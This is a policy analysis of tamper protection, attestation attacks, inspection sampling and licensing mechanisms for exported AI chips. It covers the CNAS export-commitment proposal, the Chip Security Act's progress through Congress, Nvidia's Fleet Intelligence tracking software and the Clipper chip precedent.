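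Physical attacks can also undermine remote attestation. An attack called TEE.fail gives someone with physical access to a server the key that Intel processors use to attest that they are secure, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. The attacker can then read protected data or alter the software while the server still reports that it is secure. The stolen key also works on other machines, even those with another company's processors. The attacker can pass off one Nvidia chip's attestation as coming from another. A regulator who relied on attestation could be deceived about many machines after a single successful attack.

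Commercial demand may lead to better tamper protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect AI models even when someone physically attacks the hardware. AI companies have good reason to pay for this, since a thief could copy a model worth billions of dollars. Petrie and Aarne expect the market to develop tamper-resistant hardware to protect models. The same enclosure could also protect a license check, but the chip's owner would then be paying to prevent its own tampering.

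### How long it would take

CNAS's 2024 report estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop its mechanisms. As Ansari notes, it added another 4 years for the chips to become widespread enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that protection built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, with 1 to 4 years to add it to all leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development. The totals are similar, but Aarne worked on both estimates, so they are not independent.

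Under the second estimate, if manufacturers began at the start of 2027, protected chips would displace older ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Older chips would still work after that, and smugglers could still sell them. Adding protection to existing accelerators could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think a project costing $10 million to $100 million could have a system ready in two to four years if the system proved easy to integrate.

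Prototypes are at an early stage. In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept. It would cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor, and would not meet all their security requirements. The 2025 report mentions a prototype that monitors a chip's power use. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated the full guarantee-processor design or Petrie's security blocks, or tested either against physical attack.

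### What an inspector would find

Suppose a data center in Malaysia has 50,000 chips, and its owner has altered 5 percent of them to ignore their licenses. An inspector examines 60 chips chosen at random. If every alteration leaves a visible mark, the chance that all 60 look clean is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only half the alterations leave a mark, the chance of finding one is 1 − 0.975⁶⁰, or about 78 percent. Examining another 60 chips chosen at random on a second visit would raise that to about 95 percent.

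Imperfect seals can therefore be good enough, which supports Ansari's argument that governable chips need tamper evidence more than absolute security. Ansari divides attackers into three tiers:

- Commercial companies trying to avoid rules or fees would mostly attack firmware and software, which existing techniques can largely protect.
- Well-funded groups outside government could attack selected chips with commercially available equipment.
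- States could reverse-engineer a chip or edit its circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands of chips one at a time.

For the first two tiers, protection should make cheating cost more than compliance. For states, Ansari thinks protection only needs to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, as in International Atomic Energy Agency inspections.

This argument fails when the owner alters only a few chips. In the same example, an owner who altered 50 of the 50,000 chips would have a 94 percent chance of passing the inspection, even if every alteration left a mark. The inspector would need to check about 3,000 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. Fifty chips might be enough to steal a valuable model or to link clusters that are supposed to stay separate, though they would be too few to supply a smuggling business.

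Accidental damage can also look like tampering. If 2 percent of seals broke during normal maintenance, a sample of 60 would include at least one broken seal about 70 percent of the time, even at an honest company. The inspector must also choose chips from an independent register, because an owner could report the altered ones as lost. If the owner found a way to alter chips without leaving a mark, visual checks would not detect it, however many chips were inspected.

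Most importantly, Ansari models a treaty whose members accept inspections, and the United States has no such arrangement for smuggled chips in China. Ansari also gives no cost per chip for a state-run attack. The Malaysian smuggling order was for 2,400 chips at $120 million, or $50,000 each, so a bypass costing $5,000 per chip would add only 10 percent to the price. Petrie and Aarne think a state might set up a systematic process for disabling the protection on many chips.

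### Weapons and chips compared

The comparison that follows is analysis, since no source sets the two kinds of protection side by side in this way.

Anti-tamper protection is harder for an AI chip because it has to enforce a rule as well as guard a secret. Erasing a radar's jamming algorithm keeps the algorithm secret even if the rest of the radar still works, but erasing a smuggled AI chip's keys isn't enough if the owner can still run the chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that deleting information is easier than destroying a device's ability to function. They suggest putting essential parts of a chip's design in reprogrammable circuits, so that erasing the configuration would disable the chip. The protection would then only have to keep that configuration secret.

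A spy may need only one captured missile to learn how it works, but a smuggler needs thousands of working AI chips. Protection that an expert can defeat in a week might therefore be adequate for AI chips if every chip takes another week. Petrie and Aarne draw the same contrast between attacks on AI chips, noting that stealing data may require only one device while evading licenses may require thousands or millions.

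A reusable method can erase that advantage. An attacker might spend a year and destroy a hundred chips to find a firmware flaw, then use it on every other chip in an afternoon. The shared Intel key in the TEE.fail attack and the leaked firmware in Petrie and Aarne's example pose the same danger. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying chip designs so that one method works on only a fraction of chips. This would help, but it would make the chips more expensive to design and test.

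AI chips are mass-produced, so their designers can spread development costs over far more units than a weapon program can, but each unit has to be cheap to protect. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that buyers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases and 5 percent if regulations required it. The weapon programs in GAO's 2004 review reported increases of about 10 percent. Attackers can also buy AI chips to practice on much more easily than they could buy a fighter radar.

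Chips have the advantage of a short useful life. O'Gara and colleagues assume about three years for an AI accelerator, after which a new generation can fix known flaws. A weapon's secrets may matter for decades, whereas a chip's protection could succeed by delaying attackers for a much shorter time, although older chips retain some value.

The Pentagon classifies its anti-tamper techniques, and the makers of level 4 devices also publish little. Such secrecy suits weapons better than AI chips, because foreign buyers of the chips may fear back doors and want to inspect the design. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. That could reassure buyers about the processor, but they would also need to trust the enclosure, especially if it could destroy the chip. Petrie's security blocks would be easier to open to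 inspection because his main design does not depend on keeping anything on the chip secret. The Pentagon could probably contribute more by testing such a design than by supplying a classified one.

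## Tying export permission to chip security

A radar sold abroad cannot ship until its anti-tamper protection has passed testing, and programs with good protection have found it easier to get export permission. Under some chip proposals, the government would likewise let a company sell a chip more widely if the company protects it better.

### What CNAS proposed

Aarne, Fist and Withers suggested that the Commerce Department make "advance export market commitments". Before anyone had built a suitable chip, the department would specify the security it required and promise to allow exports of chips that met the requirements. The proposal resembles the advance market commitments that donors have used for vaccines, in which they promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet so that companies will risk the money to develop it. In the CNAS version, the government offers companies access to customers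 whom export controls would otherwise put out of reach, instead of buying the product itself.

Export licenses would then vary with a chip's security features. A chip with little more than signed firmware might be exported freely to an established cloud company in an allied country, while a reseller in a country with a smuggling problem might get only chips that also report their location. Since the stronger features will take years to develop, the requirements would tighten in stages. CNAS also wants red-teaming, in which experts attack a mechanism to find its weaknesses, so that the government doesn't reward protection that fails.

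When the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in October 2023, three months before the CNAS report, it asked for technical solutions that would keep controlled chips from being combined in large numbers to train powerful models. It also raised the possibility of exempting hardware with such limits.

### Who pays for the protection

The Pentagon pays to develop and buy its weapons, so it can require protection in the contract. Even so, its program managers put the work off when they had no separate funding for it. A chip company has to spend its own money on a feature that many of its customers don't want, so it will do so only if a rule requires it or the extra sales cover the cost.

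Suppose a company makes a million AI chips a year, and protection adds $600 to the cost of each, or 2 percent of a $30,000 price. Protecting all of them costs $600 million. If the company earns $15,000 on every additional chip it exports, it needs to export 40,000 more to break even. Suppose the Commerce Department promises access to markets that would buy 60,000 more chips, earning the company $900 million. The company should accept if it trusts the promise. If it sees only an even chance that a later administration will keep the promise, the expected gain falls to $450 million, which is less than the cost of protection. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the commitment has to be credible as well as generous. Export policy has changed often enough since 2022 to make a company cautious.

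Some sellers respond to this kind of reward. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring export licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). An executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, complained that honest customers now face another layer of compliance, but told Martin that the company would adopt Nvidia's tracking software if promising to do so would help win approval. The software is free, so this is weak evidence that sellers would pay for a tamper-responsive enclosure.

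### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, relies more on a requirement than a reward. The original text gave the Commerce Department six months to require location verification for exported AI chips. It also directed Commerce and the Defense Department to assess further mechanisms, including protection against tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026, which allows a year and makes location verification optional. The most detailed later text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, drafted in June for the House defense bill. It covers chips for AI data centers and accepts several kinds of "chip security mechanism":

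- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from a US company that keeps continuous control of the chips or from another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- anything else that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

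Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a group that lobbies for a harder line on China, describes the bill as requiring technical measures from chip manufacturers. But under Huizenga's text, Commerce could accept manual chip counts of the kind Nvidia already did at Megaspeed.

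If the president signed this text on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on its chosen mechanisms by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. The rule could use only techniques feasible on the day the act became law. The text also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. It therefore does not require operating licenses that stop a chip, or the secure enclosures that would protect them.

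Protection against tampering comes later. By the end of 2028, Commerce would have to assess methods of preventing it, including their effect on performance and whether they introduce new vulnerabilities, and estimate what an attacker would have to spend to defeat them at scale. Nobody has published a good estimate for AI chips, and without one it is difficult to say how much protection is enough. Commerce could then require better mechanisms within two years of finishing the assessment, so perhaps not until the end of 2030. In the 2025 text, the Defense Department was to help carry out the assessment. It is now one of three departments that Commerce must consult.

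The reward is weaker than the one CNAS wanted. Commerce must require some mechanism on every covered export, but it only has to send Congress any recommendations it has for loosening export rules on secured chips. A company that developed better protection than the law required would have no guarantee that it could sell to more countries.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the March version for calling inspections "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, so Rehman argues for random visits or very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman has no legal training, but the Malaysian smuggling case, in which the chips left after an inspection, supports the argument. The wording would still let Commerce write unannounced visits into its rule. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long and assumes, without offering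 evidence, that industry lobbying extended them. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner.

### Where the act stands

In July 2026 the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills were set to join the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it usually becomes law. The last obstacle was Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills.

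As of December 4, 2026, the act had not become law and Congress had not released the final text of the defense bill. Negotiators may have changed the provisions in Huizenga's draft. Faisal describes the act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that location verification is still optional.

Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would limit how much a company could gain from chip security. For at least 18 months, it would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. During the ban, a company could not expect better security to win it permission to sell its best chips to China. The reward would have to come from sales to countries such as Malaysia, where Commerce now requires licenses because of the risk of diversion. Congress's power to block licenses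 would also make it harder for Commerce to make promises years in advance.

### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, has objected to the act's requirements as "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, sponsors the act with Huizenga. But Foster says Nvidia told him that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarized in November 2026. Foster has an interest in saying so, and the conversation was private.

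Nvidia's products are better evidence. In December 2025 the company presented software that lets data center customers track where their chips are, and said the software had no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the service, called Fleet Intelligence, was free to customers with any of Nvidia's last three generations of data center chips, beginning with the H100's. Tracking is therefore feasible on chips that companies have already bought. The association's objection is stronger against mechanisms that must survive a physical attack by the owner, which nobody has shown on a leading AI chip, but the June text would not require those in its first years.

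On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that Fleet Intelligence records feed into government audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that chips are where they should be. This was the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress over reports of advanced chips reaching China. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that called the announcement a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied to strip a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks asked why the company now supported such legislation after spending $5 million to fight that act.

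The new rule has limited reach. Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. The requirement applies to cloud companies, so a university or a shell company posing as an ordinary business might escape it. An owner intending to smuggle chips can also switch off the software, which would alert Nvidia but not stop the chips from working.

Nvidia has been more consistent in opposing remote shutdown. Its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", the company said in August 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit such features, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This argument does not rule out timed location checks, which give outsiders no control over the chip, but it applies much more directly to operating licenses. If someone stole the license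 issuer's key or broke into its licensing system, an attack on one company could affect customers around the world.

### Whether buyers would trust it

Critics usually cite the precedent of the Clipper chip, which had a government back door. The Clinton administration introduced it in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls with a secret algorithm. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen to a call, and few private customers wanted the chip.

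The chip also failed to guarantee the access that the government had designed it to provide. Each call began with a data field that investigators needed to find the right key, and the receiving chip checked this field with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random fields until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average, and then communicate with strong encryption that investigators could not decrypt. The chip's tamper resistance did not prevent this because Blaze's method did not require opening the chip. Outside review before the launch could have found the flaw, but the secrecy of the design made such review difficult.

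Chinese officials have raised the same fear about AI chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained back doors, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that it did. Parameter, an investor site, later reported that Chinese officials had blocked domestic companies from buying Nvidia hardware after security reviews. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the chip measures in the US defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). But China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its objections do not show how much buyers in Indonesia or Saudi Arabia would share this fear.

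If buyers elsewhere share the fear, American rules could push them toward other suppliers, whose chips would carry no American controls. Huizenga's text addresses this risk by requiring Commerce to compare foreign chips with American ones every year and allowing it to waive the requirements. To grant a waiver, Commerce would have to find that the requirements put an undue burden on US competitiveness, that foreign chips without such mechanisms were available in sufficient volume, that the mechanisms were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers could not solve the problem. Congress would get 30 days' notice and the figures behind the decision.

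Supporters of governable chips answer that a chip's design can limit what the United States could do to a customer. Publishing the design, as Petrie and Aarne propose for their guarantee processor, is one way to let buyers check for back doors.

Offline licenses would reduce customers' fear of a sudden shutdown. A customer could receive a license as a file and load it by hand, so the chip would never need a connection to the issuer. With a six-month license loaded, the customer would have up to six months to find other chips if relations with Washington broke down. But a smuggler could also keep using a chip until its license expired, so longer licenses would reassure honest buyers but weaken enforcement.

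Control over firmware updates matters at least as much, because a new version could add a back door that was not in the design the buyer inspected. The chip could require several parties to sign an update before accepting it, perhaps including a government the buyer trusts. No country could then change the rules alone. But any signatory could also delay an urgent security patch, giving attackers more time to exploit the flaw.
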